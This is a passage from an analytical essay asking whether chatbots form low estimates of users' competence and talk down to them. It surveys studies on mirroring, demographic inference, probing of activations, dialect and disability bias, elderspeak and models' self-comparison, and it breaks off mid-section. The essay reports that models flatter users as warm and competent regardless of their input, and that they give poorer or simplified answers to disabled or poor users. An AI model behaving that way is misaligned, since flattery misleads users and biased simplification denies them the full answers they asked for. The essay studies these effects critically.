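People in conversation tend to pick up each other's vocabulary and sentence length, which linguists call convergence. To test whether language models do the same, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's part in dialogues from everyday life, film scripts and radio interviews. They compared each generated turn with what the original speaker had said at that point, and with a random line from the same collection. One of their measures compares the length of a turn, a, with the length of the reply, b:

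similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

A 10-word remark and a 30-word reply score 0.5, and two turns of equal length score 1. Other measures covered function words (such as pronouns and articles), repeated names and the share of words that were new.

The models' turns matched the previous speaker's turn significantly more closely than random lines did in 81% of comparisons on length, 85% of those on reused words and all of those on repeated names. They also matched it significantly more closely than the original human replies did in 62.5% of comparisons on length and 79% of those on reused words.

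Models trained only to predict text generally converged more than the versions tuned to follow instructions. Mirroring therefore seems to come largely from text prediction, and post-training reduces it. However, Blevins and colleagues asked the models to continue a dialogue rather than answer a user's question, and they didn't measure technical depth.

Zhou and colleagues studied writing requests, which are closer to ordinary use. They had a model translate Chinese requests into English at set levels, from 1 to 4, on five parts of a rubric for learners' essays: content, organization, vocabulary, language use (mostly grammar) and mechanics (mostly spelling and punctuation). Replies to less fluent requests copied their vocabulary and organization but not their spelling mistakes. A one-level increase in one part of the rubric was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality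 of the reply, on a five-point scale. By comparison, making the model ten times larger raised quality by about 0.21 points.

Mirroring can't account for all of this. Mechanics and content had the two largest effects on quality, but the replies didn't reproduce the poor spelling. Zhou and colleagues suggest that mechanics and content affect how clearly a request comes across, which suggests that the model misunderstood some requests. The translating model's instructions described the lowest level of content as vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas, so some translations probably left out part of the original request. The language model that judged the replies could see a good translation of the original, and may have marked down a sensible reply to a vaguer request. A person whose request is unclear can get a worse answer without the model having estimated anything about them.

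### When users state who they are

These small effects seem at odds with Claude 3 Opus's large losses in the biography experiment. The most likely explanation is that models respond differently to a stated fact about a user than to a faint sign of it.

One reason is that models often miss faint signs of who the user is. In an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, Llama and GPT-5.2 named the user's race correctly more than 99% of the time when the memory stated that the user was Black. All three models in the experiment did so less than 2% of the time after an earlier conversation with a Black user.

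Weeber and colleagues looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait. They found significant differences in 20 when users stated the trait in their message, in nine when the model saw a real earlier conversation, and in one when it saw only a name in the system prompt. They suggest that a model treats an explicit mention of a trait as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer. That would be a reasonable guess, because people don't usually mention their age before a question unless they think it matters.

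Stating an age can have the opposite effect from revealing it indirectly. In Weeber and colleagues' experiment, older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only if they stated their age. In real conversations where users didn't state their age, Kearney and colleagues found lower recommendations for older users, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger users. The studies used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a general assumption that older workers earn more should have the same effect however the model learned the user's age.

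Evidence from activations suggests that models' representations of stated and unstated traits overlap only in part. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on explicit statements did badly on natural conversations. But in Llama, probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on other natural conversations and 0.72 on explicit statements.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, found more agreement between the two. They gave models either a profile of a user or a conversation in which GPT-4o played that user asking for career advice, followed by the same 18 questions from a survey of values. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning answered more consistently across the two formats. But human raters judged that the conversations explicitly mentioned an average of 3.6 of the user's five attributes, so the experiment mostly compared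 two ways of stating the same facts.

The biography experiments are therefore weak evidence about users who merely write plainly. The experiments with real conversations are closer to that situation, but their questions called for yes, no or a number. Such answers can't be simplified, so these experiments would not have detected the difference between the two answers about road salt.

### Changing the user and keeping the question

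An experiment could separate the model's response to the person from its response to the wording by keeping the question fixed and varying only what the model is told about the user. For example, "Why does salt melt the ice on roads?" could follow either "I left school at fifteen" or "I have a chemistry degree". The question's style, topic and clarity would be the same for both users.

The added remark is also text, though, and plain writing may simply tend to follow mentions of leaving school. A further condition could test for this by starting with "My neighbor left school at fifteen", which has almost the same words but describes someone else. In a last condition, the remark would stay the same while the question switched to technical English. The four routes predict different results:

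| Route | Remark about the user changes | Same remark, but about a neighbor | Question reworded, remark unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about the person | Answer changes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Mirroring | Little effect | Little effect | Answer changes |
| Topic | Answer may change | Same effect as a remark about the user | Answer changes if the topic does |
| Misunderstanding | Little effect | Little effect | Answer changes |

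The experimenter could tell mirroring from misunderstanding by having the model restate the question before answering it, since a model that had misunderstood would restate it wrongly. The neighbor condition isn't perfect, because the model might assume that the neighbor is the one who wants to know. Each condition would also need many questions, each answered several times.

Several studies have partly separated the effect of the person from the effect of the wording. The MIT study used matched biographies that varied little except in education, but its questions were multiple-choice and no biography described someone other than the user. In their explicit condition, Tonneau and colleagues changed only a line in the chatbot's memory, but they studied race and gender. Holmov and colleagues controlled the wording most strictly, by editing the model's activations and leaving the whole text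 unchanged, but such an edit may change more than the model's estimate of the user.

Upadhyay and colleagues came closest to measuring the right kind of answer, because they looked for lost technical content in open-ended replies. But they had no condition in which the disability was someone else's. Replacing "I use a wheelchair" with "My brother uses a wheelchair" would have helped show whether the models were simplifying for the user or just reacting to the mention of a wheelchair.

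## What would make an inference a judgment of competence

Suppose tests showed that a chatbot explains road salt more plainly when a user says "I left school at fifteen", but not when the user says the same about a neighbor. The chatbot's answer would then depend on something it had inferred about the user. But it might have inferred only that the user left school at fifteen, which isn't an opinion about what the user can do.

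### Three inferences from one remark

The remark could lead a model to infer any of these:

- This user left school early.
- This user will misread a technical answer.
- This user is not able.

Leaving school early is a fact about someone's past, and people do it for many reasons, including money and family. Only the other two inferences concern competence. The prediction about misreading covers only one kind of text, whereas "not able" is a general verdict that would apply equally to tax forms and medical decisions.

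A chatbot can give a plainer answer because of a user's remark about their schooling, without judging the user's competence, if plain wording tends to follow such remarks in its training text. Similarly, a cashier can give a discount to anyone with a student card without having an opinion about whether the student is poor.

All three inferences can produce the same answer about salt, so we need to look at other behavior to tell them apart. Suppose the user now reports that the salt did nothing last night at −25 °C. A chatbot that had inferred only that the user would struggle with technical prose would have no reason to doubt this. One that had inferred that the user was generally incapable might ask whether they had read the thermometer correctly.

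Missing detail doesn't even show that the chatbot's estimate of the reader was low. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) examined advice on quitting smoking from six models, for users at four stages of life who were novices, informed or experts. Self-described experts got fewer basic facts than novices who asked the same question, for instance about prescription drugs and telephone quit lines. The models may have left out what they assumed an expert would know. The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a chatbot could omit the −21 °C limit because it overestimated the reader.

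Overestimates may be the more common mistake. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and compared users' expertise with the level that Copilot's answers seemed to be written for. That level was too high in 57.4% of conversations and too low in 4.23%. However, a chatbot that always wrote for a moderately informed reader would also write above the level of most beginners, without estimating anything about them.

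### Three accounts of belief

A judgment is a kind of belief, so whether a chatbot can make one depends partly on what beliefs are. Philosophers' accounts fall into three main groups.

On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that has a certain content and that the system uses in inference. A chatbot would believe that the early leaver will misread a technical answer if its activations contained a state with that content and that state combined with other information to shape its replies. For example, if the user asked for a book, the state should lead the chatbot to recommend an introductory one. A state that only made the wording plainer would hardly count as a belief.

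Dispositional accounts identify a belief with a pattern of behavior. Someone who believes it is raining tends to take an umbrella, says yes when asked, and is surprised to find the street dry. If a chatbot judged a user to be less competent, the pattern would include simplifying technical answers, checking that the user has followed them, and predicting, when asked, that the user will have difficulty. Revealed belief, as Choi and colleagues measured it, is a small part of such a pattern.

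On an interpretive account, a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of its behavior as a whole. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions two versions. Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that we interpret others by assuming that they are broadly rational and mostly right. Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a belief to a system if doing so helps us predict what it will do. An interpreter would attribute to the chatbot a low estimate of the early leaver's competence if this predicted its answers better than the hypothesis that it replies to plain questions in plain language.

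These accounts can disagree about the same chatbot. If a chatbot showed the whole pattern of behavior because of hundreds of separate habits, with no single state behind them, it would have the belief on a dispositional account but not on a representational one. The accounts also vary in how much they require. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a very fine-grained theory might require the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts them, while a very coarse one might imply that a chess computer has beliefs.

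### Standards for beliefs inside a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by asking them to choose which one to bet a dollar on. This doesn't work for a language model, because money doesn't motivate it, but researchers can read and change every number it computes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, before we call it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote these standards for a general representation of truth, which would mark any statement as true or false, but the standards are also useful for the narrower question of whether a model represents its user as more or less competent.

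The best candidate so far for a judgment of competence comes from *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025). Deas and McKeown used a model from social psychology in which first impressions have two dimensions, warmth and competence. Competence here means the ability to act on one's intentions. They had three small open models (Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B) each write 274,830 messages as if from users with specified traits, such as "caring and unintelligent". Then they trained probes to recover the traits from the models' activations. The best competence probes reached F1 scores between 75 and 85 out of 100.

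**Accuracy** requires the readings to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. When human raters compared pairs of these messages, their choices matched the intended level of competence fairly well (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the users were invented, so the probes were accurate about how an incapable person is supposed to sound. One of Llama's "unintelligent" users begins, "hey i dont no alot bout computors". Results with real people are worse. Kimi K2.6 did no better than chance on education, and the models that estimated colleagues' knowledge from Slack messages were often far off.

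The competence probes beat a word-count classifier at most layers of all three models. Garg asks for this kind of comparison, although Garg's own baseline also counted short strings of letters, which would catch patterns of misspelling. Deas and McKeown acknowledge that word counts capture differences in style poorly, and style is much of what distinguishes their competent users from their incompetent ones, so a stronger baseline might narrow the gap.

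**Coherence** requires the readings to fit together. If A is "this user can follow the chemistry" and B is "this user can follow the physics", then

p(A) + p(not A) = 1 and p(A and B) ≤ p(A)

Rephrasing A should also leave its probability unchanged. Probes can badly fail even these seemingly trivial conditions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had detected the truth of common facts with more than 80% accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences. A probe for competence could fail in the same way by giving, for example, a low reading to both "I can't follow this" and "I can follow this". The edits by Holmov and colleagues give reason for caution, since changing one attribute of a user often changed the model's answers about other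 attributes.

**Uniformity** means the model encodes the belief in the same way whatever the subject. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons, because researchers who have checked a reading on one subject can then trust it on another. Probes for user attributes have generalized poorly. Those that Holmov and colleagues trained on explicit statements did badly on natural conversations.

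A model that encodes competence in the same way for every subject can still estimate a person's competence differently from one subject to the next. It could rate the early leaver high on car engines and low on spectroscopy, and both ratings could be correct. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people's ratings of their own expertise varied between subtopics. Some participants also raised their ratings during a session as they became familiar with the material, or lowered them after meeting an unfamiliar concept.

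**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone on what to take out in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

The evidence for competence is correlational. Deas and McKeown applied their probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. Messages with higher competence readings got answers that a larger model rated as better and that contained fewer hedging terms. In Llama-3.1 8B, the coefficient for hedging was −1.18. Since e^(−1.18) ≈ 0.31, a message given a probability of 1 of coming from a competent user would get about 69% fewer hedging terms than one given a probability of 0, if the messages and replies were equally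 long. The coefficient for quality was 0.39, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5.

A vague message could cause a model both to estimate the user's competence as low and to answer poorly, without the estimate and the answer affecting each other. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the estimate while keeping the message the same. Chen and colleagues did this with the model's estimate of the user's education, and the answers changed. This shows that the model uses its estimate of schooling, which isn't a matter of ability. The study that does concern ability doesn't show that the model uses its estimate when answering.

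### The case against any beliefs at all

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that language models have no beliefs, in which case they can't judge anyone. Grzankowski and colleagues call this view deflationism and divide the arguments for it into two kinds.

If a model has some capacity, it should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough. When small changes to a task make it fail, we should become less confident that the capacity explains its successes. This argument from robustness has some force for user models. In the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, the way a user signaled their race affected the answers more than the race itself did. We wouldn't expect that if the model had a stable opinion about the person.

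But a failure can have other causes. Many models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they process the word in chunks and never receive the separate letters. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. A defender of user models could likewise say that a model has an opinion about its user but often misses the signs that should trigger it. That reply needs a specific account of which signs the model misses, because otherwise it would excuse any inconsistency.

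Other deflationary arguments appeal to how the system was trained or how it works. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind", because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Others argue that a language model only predicts the next word, so beliefs play no part in what it does.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's training objective with how the system meets it. Natural selection favored reproduction, and human beings came to track the truth in the process. Andreas's network likewise learned to represent the type of author, although its training rewarded only prediction.

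Grzankowski and colleagues add that an explanation in terms of prediction can replace one in terms of belief only if the two compete and the first is better. Usually they don't compete. Describing a model's matrix multiplications doesn't show that it has no beliefs, just as describing someone's neurons doesn't show that they had no reasons for what they did. "It predicts the next token" also isn't a particularly good explanation, since it fits any answer a model could give. Attributing a belief to the model at least lets us predict what it will do next.

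Their reply works less well against more specific explanations. A chatbot might give a plain answer because the question was plain, or because it thinks the user couldn't follow a technical answer. These explanations compete, and an experiment can decide between them. The first is a far more serious challenge to the claim that a chatbot has judged its user than the general explanation that it predicts the next token.

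Grzankowski and colleagues think that we can sometimes attribute beliefs and desires to language models, because these states needn't involve anything very demanding, but that we should be more cautious about consciousness. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, where they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They argue that we make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole network of attitudes at once. On this view, someone who describes a chatbot as explaining salt to a beginner has already credited it with knowing some chemistry, wanting to help and having a view of what the beginner knows.

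Cappelen and Dever's view, even if right, doesn't settle what a chatbot believes about the early leaver. A full-blown agent could believe that someone left school at fifteen, write plainly out of habit, and have no opinion about their abilities.

### How a judgment should respond to evidence

Four features distinguish a judgment of competence from other beliefs about a user. It concerns what the person can do. It holds across tasks that need the same ability, so a chatbot that simplifies the chemistry of road salt for someone should also simplify the chemistry of antifreeze. It changes in response to evidence that the person is able, and it affects what the chatbot explains, checks or leaves out.

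Responsiveness to counter-evidence is the most useful of these for telling the three inferences apart. Suppose the early leaver explains correctly why salt stops working in extreme cold. They still left school at fifteen, so an answer based only on that fact has no reason to change. An estimate of what they can follow should rise. In the standard theory of rational belief, it rises according to Bayes' rule:

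odds after = odds before × p(explanation | can follow) / p(explanation | can't follow)

Suppose people who could follow a technical answer are 20 times as likely to give such an explanation as people who couldn't. If the model started with a 20% probability that the early leaver could follow one, the odds go from 1:4 to 5:1, or 83%. For a user who never mentioned school, the probability might rise from 50% to 95%. The gap between the two users shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12, and the difference between the answers they get should shrink too.

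The user would have to give the explanation in plain words. If they used technical language, the chatbot might use it too simply because it mirrors its users' style, and this would look like a revised estimate of the user's competence. A sentence like "the salty water freezes too once it's cold enough" would show understanding without changing the style.

Existing experiments come close to this test in different ways. In the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues constructed, a probe of Gemma's activations often inferred a user's group from stereotypical interests, even when the user had stated a different group. A rational estimate would have given more weight to the statement. But the interests and the statement were both signs of group membership, so the result doesn't show how a model would treat evidence of ability.

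Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, examined whether models revise what they have inferred. They gave 12 recent models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then set tasks such as choosing a birthday present for the user or describing their apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of its claims about the users went beyond what the facts supported. These claims were somewhat less common for users who defied a stereotype (37.0%) than for users who fitted one (44.8%), so facts about the individual may have reduced them somewhat.

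In a smaller test, each model kept a written profile of the user and updated it over eight rounds of conversation. The five models that added inferences fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their earlier ones, while two others replaced 70% to 82%. The instructions told the models to preserve what they had already recorded, so the low removal rates may not show resistance to revision. The test also used only two invented users, and Sun and colleagues call the result suggestive.

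An expert question can be evidence of ability. One of Upadhyay and colleagues' questions asks for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation "using risk-neutral valuation and Itô's lemma". Few people without training in the subject would put it like that. If the model's answers were based on evidence about what the user could follow, this wording should have counted far more than a mention of a screen reader. Yet human raters mostly preferred the answers without a disclosure, so asking expert questions apparently didn't protect users from getting worse answers. Similarly, in the study by Gupta and colleagues, students who had passed one of the world's hardest entrance exams still got simpler explanations if they were poor.

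Such results may mean that the models formed a low estimate of users' ability that good evidence failed to change, as happens with human prejudice. Or the models may have learned that plain language follows mentions of disability or poverty, without estimating anyone's ability. If a model restores the detail once a user shows understanding, that is good evidence that it had estimated the user's ability. If it doesn't, we learn much less, because a prejudice and a habit of style would both produce that result.

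### Rating someone else

There is much clearer evidence that models will rate the competence of people described to them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and a random sample of 2,000 unmatched tweets in the two varieties. They inserted each text into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

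The 12 models tested ranged from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-2 associated African American English most strongly with the adjectives "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4's list for the dialect also included "ignorant", but when the prompt named African Americans as a group, its list included "intelligent" and "brilliant". All the models assigned speakers of the dialect a lower IQ and matched them with less prestigious jobs. Training with human ratings made the associations with the named group more favorable but had no clear effect on those with the dialect.

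These models are old, but the pattern hasn't disappeared. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found stereotypical associations with an urban variety of Dutch in most of the models it tested. These associations were strongest for social class, where ratings of the two varieties differed by more than 40 points on average, although class is closer to the early leaver's schooling than to ability. One model, Qwen3-30B, showed the opposite associations on five of six attributes.

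For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two managers discuss a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. Some candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some also had a stated gender, nationality or caste. A version of GPT-5 labeled the conversations for eight kinds of harm, including infantilization, which means questioning a candidate's competence or independence because of a disability. Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7% contained at least one of the harms, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. All of Llama-3.1 8B's conversations about disabled candidates contained infantilization. In one, a manager asks of a blind applicant, "how will she manage a classroom and interact with students?"

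The comparison with the other candidate exaggerates the effect on infantilization, because the definition counts only doubts that are due to a disability, and these can hardly arise for a candidate without one. A fairer baseline would include any doubt about competence. The models were also writing dialogue for two characters, and a manager may raise a doubt so that the other character can answer it. Some of the stereotypes were about strengths. The models often credited autistic candidates with exceptional focus or pattern recognition, which Phutane and colleagues count as a separate harm.

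Still, both studies show that models can associate dialect or disability with low competence and express this in text, but not that a model does the same to the person it is talking to. A model has to describe the speaker to complete Hofmann's sentence, but it can answer a question about road salt without describing anyone. The consequences also differ, since a low rating of a job candidate affects whether the managers hire them, whereas a low rating of a user would have to affect how the chatbot explains things. The same association might cause both ratings, but a model could have it and apply it only when asked to assess someone's character.

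Deas and McKeown found that a model can judge the same text differently depending on whether it is asked about the user or about an author. They showed each model messages that it had written on behalf of users with known traits and asked for its impression of either "me" or "the author of the following text". Llama-3.1 8B's answers about competence matched the intended trait 65% of the time when the question was about an author, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when it was about "me". The models tended to tell users that they were warm and competent, whatever the users had written. Versions without instruction tuning didn't necessarily do this, so post-training may teach models to flatter users.

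A model's answer can be more flattering than its activations. Deas and McKeown ran their competence probe on tweets without asking the model about the author. In Llama, the readings fell as the text became more typical of African American English (a correlation of −0.52). They were also lower for texts in the dialect than for versions with the same meaning in standard English. This brings Hofmann's finding closer to how a model represents the person it is answering, though the tweets weren't requests for help. The remaining step would be to take a real question in the dialect, raise the competence reading without changing the wording, and see whether the answer improves.

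## Whether a low estimate of a user amounts to condescension

A chatbot may not be condescending even if it judges that the early school leaver couldn't follow a full answer about road salt. Condescension means treating someone as less able while assuming superiority over them, often in a kindly manner, and a low estimate is only one part of that.

### From a courtesy to a fault

In the eighteenth century, condescension was usually a good thing. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it as voluntarily stepping down from superiority to equality with one's inferiors. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), the clergyman Mr. Collins praises his patron, Lady Catherine, for her "affability and condescension", meaning that she talks to him despite her rank. The word became a reproach as people stopped accepting such differences in rank, because treating someone as an equal in this sense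 implies that they are inferior.

Someone who condescends, in the modern sense, usually has a low estimate of the other person, feels superior to them, speaks in a way that shows both, and lacks good grounds for doing so.

A speaker's grounds for condescension may be bad even when the speaker has the facts right. Philosophers have made a similar point about arrogance, a close relative of condescension. Tiberius and Walker (1998), in *Arrogance*, argue that some arrogant people are right about their abilities. The chess champion Garry Kasparov seemed arrogant, and he was the best human player in the world. Austen's Mr. Darcy surpasses the villagers he looks down on, by the villagers' own standards. Tiberius and Walker conclude that arrogance is a way of relating to people. Arrogant people think their talents make them better human beings, so they expect deference and assume that others have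 nothing to offer them. The tennis player Martina Hingis was delighted with her own game but made friends with the players she regularly beat, which suggests that she was only self-confident.

A professor can be right that a student knows little chemistry and still condescend to the student. Even a well-founded estimate of the student's knowledge doesn't imply that the student's questions and preferences count for less.

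In *Arrogance, Anger and Debate*, Tanesini (2018) agrees that believing oneself superior isn't enough for arrogance, and adds that it isn't necessary either. Some people act as if they were superior in order to quiet their self-doubt. Tiberius and Walker would say that such people only seem arrogant, whereas Tanesini thinks they are a central case. On her account, their self-esteem depends on outdoing others, so they put others down, perhaps with a condescending laugh when open anger would be rude. Her account fits a politician brushing off a reporter better than it fits a kindly nurse. It also fits a chatbot poorly, since a chatbot has no obvious self-esteem to protect.

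*Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) uses a definition from a 2022 competition, which says that patronizing language reveals a superior attitude, often without the writer's awareness. The paper's English data come from *Don't Patronize Me!*, a set of 10,469 news passages that annotators rated from 0 to 4. This dataset divides patronizing language into seven types. Three could easily appear in a chatbot's answer: making assumptions about a group, giving advice in a voice of authority, and offering a shallow solution to a serious problem. The others are posing as a savior, expressing pity, using poetic metaphors for hardship, and praising hardship as beautiful. Several of these types don't require a low estimate of anyone's ability, since a writer can pity refugees and still think them highly capable.

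Such labels describe how a passage sounds, which is weak evidence of what its writer thinks. Even a patronizing tone is hard to identify reliably. The best detector that Xiang and colleagues built found only about half of the patronizing passages, and over 40% of the passages it flagged were not patronizing.

### Four cases

Four simple cases help to separate the parts.

Suppose a doctor speaks plainly to every patient, including patients who are doctors. The doctor does this without estimating what any particular patient can understand, so it isn't condescending, unless the habit came from a belief that patients in general are slow. The same would be true of a chatbot that wrote at the same level for everyone.

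A tutor might think a pupil is dim but still explain everything in full and take every question seriously. The pupil might object to this low estimate if they found out about it, but the tutor hasn't talked down to them.

An automated tax form reads, "Let's pop your name in this little box!" Every taxpayer gets the same line, so it isn't based on an estimate of the reader, and a form can't feel superior. People might well call the form condescending, but they would be describing its tone or criticizing whoever wrote it.

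A speaker who kindly slows down and picks easy words for a stranger is being helpful if the stranger has just asked them to repeat a question. But if the speaker has noticed only a foreign accent, the same well-meant words are condescending, because an accent alone doesn't justify assuming that the stranger needs simpler language.

A chatbot that simplified its answer because the user left school at fifteen would be most like this last speaker. It would have some grounds for using easier words but none for leaving out the temperature limit. None of the four cases depends on a sense of superiority, which is also the part of condescension that is hardest to find in a chatbot.

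### Talking down without ill will

People who talk down to others often mean well. The best-studied example is elderspeak, which many people use with the old. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) describes it as slow, high-pitched speech with short words, endearments such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you". A caregiver helping someone dress might say "we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" Earlier research found elderspeak in almost a quarter of the utterances that older people in care heard. Signs of age such as wrinkles, hair color and voice can be enough to trigger it. *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020), a review of 83 articles, concludes that elderspeak comes mainly from ageism, and that signs of old age or impairment lead younger caregivers to simplify their speech.

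Researchers call this overaccommodation, which means adjusting to a listener more than the listener needs. Caregivers mostly intend it to comfort people or help them understand. But *Words and Language Matter*, a review of language in older people's healthcare, notes that it can also come from a need for control. The review's example is "You don't want CPR? Do you?", which is phrased as a question but leaves the patient little choice.

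Listeners can mind being talked down to even when the speaker means well. Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, showed 45 patients two videos of the same hospital scene, one with a nurse speaking neutrally and one with a nurse using elderspeak. The patients were about 82 on average and had no serious cognitive impairment. Forty preferred the neutral version, one preferred elderspeak and four had no preference. On a five-point scale, they rated the statement "I feel treated disrespectfully" at 1.16 for neutral speech and 3.96 for elderspeak. Some also found the neutral nurse warmer. A few said it depended on the relationship, and that a nurse they had known for a long time could call them "my dear".

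The elderspeak in these videos consisted of endearments, informal address, "we" in place of "you", and loud, slow, exaggerated speech. The patients were therefore reacting mainly to manner, and their reactions are little evidence of how people respond to simplified content. García makes the same distinction. Shorter sentences can help older people understand without offending them, while exaggerated intonation can make even a complex sentence sound condescending. The patronizing effect seems to come from several such features together.

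These findings may not apply directly to written chatbot responses, which have no intonation. But they suggest that simplification and a patronizing tone should be measured separately. A reader who never saw the fuller version might find nothing patronizing in the answers that lost content in the experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues. The same reader would easily notice the patronizing tone of Claude 3 Opus's remarks about Alexei's village.

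People can also talk down to others by playing down their own abilities. Dupree and Fiske (2019), in *Self-presentation in interracial settings*, found that white liberals in the United States present themselves as less competent to members of minorities than to other white people. In campaign speeches by white presidential candidates, Democrats used significantly fewer words about power and agency when they addressed minority audiences, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's summary of the study. Speeches to different audiences may also differ in subject, so the study's experiments are better evidence. In them, white liberals addressing a Black person were more likely than conservatives to choose simpler words, such as "happy" instead of "euphoric".

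The effect was small. The abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The competence downshift by white liberals* (2019), calls it "possibly unintentional but ultimately patronizing". The blog also notes that social psychology has had trouble with replication. If the effect is real, it resembles condescension in Johnson's sense, a step down toward someone the speaker has placed lower. The magazine suggests that conservatives may hold the same stereotypes but care less about getting along with the listener. In that case, the behavior requires both a low estimate of the listener and a wish to be liked, and developers train chatbots to be friendly.

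### The argument for functional condescension

Since people can condescend without malice or awareness, a chatbot wouldn't need either. The question is whether its internal states could do the work that condescension does in a person. A functional attitude is a state that plays the role of an attitude in guiding inference and behavior, whether or not anything is felt. An argument that some chatbots have such an attitude toward some users could go like this:

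1. The model has an internal state that represents the user as less able.
2. That state changes how the model treats the user, for instance by making it leave things out or take a soothing tone.
3. The model also represents itself as more able than the user, and this comparison contributes to the treatment.
4. The low estimate, or the treatment based on it, is unwarranted.
5. States that work together in this way are functional condescension.

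The first premise is plausible but unproven, since Deas and McKeown's competence probes may largely detect writing style. The second premise also goes beyond the evidence, because they didn't test whether changing what the probes detect changes the model's answers. According to the research on people, easier words alone don't make the treatment condescending.

The fourth premise will be true of some conversations and false of others, though models are often overconfident. In Lee's test, which had models match exam answers to writers of different ages, three of the six models did about as well as chance but reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. Still, it's possible to be wrong about someone without condescending to them. Tanesini points out that people can overrate themselves by honest mistake, without smugness or contempt, and someone can underrate another person just as innocently.

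One could object to the fifth premise that condescension plays a larger role in people than this. Condescending people tend to dismiss what others think, whereas chatbots are notorious for agreeing with their users. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are arrogant in Tiberius and Walker's sense. It is a weaker defense against the charge of condescension, because people also condescend when they humor someone by agreeing with a person they consider too fragile or too foolish to argue with.

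### Whether models compare themselves with their users

The third premise is the weakest, because a model could estimate that a user won't follow a technical answer without representing its own ability, just as a thermostat can detect that a room is cold without comparing the room's temperature with its own.

The most direct evidence of how models compare humans with AI comes from a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have all worked this out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, which is the answer when everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is too. A player's guess therefore indicates how far they expect others to reason. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational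 Than Humans*, had 28 models play 50 times each against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you". Twenty-one guessed lower against AI than against humans, typically 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as most rational, other AI systems second and humans last.

However, the results don't establish a low opinion of people. A guess of 20 is the best reply to an average of 30, and Kim reports that human players most often guess between about 22 and 33, so the models were predicting human play fairly accurately. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AI systems is also weak. The averages differed by only about one point, and the phrase "models like you" gives a player a reason to expect opponents who reason just as it does, which isn't a reason to feel superior to them.

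*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people actually made. This doesn't contradict Kim, since a model could overestimate people and still place them below AI, but it counts against the idea that models generally have low expectations of their users.

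Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, come closer to a comparison between a model and a user. They had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimate how many of ten science questions they would get right. The models then did the same while playing an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. Xu and Wen's group calculated

overplacement = (confidence as other − accuracy as other) − (confidence as self − accuracy as self)

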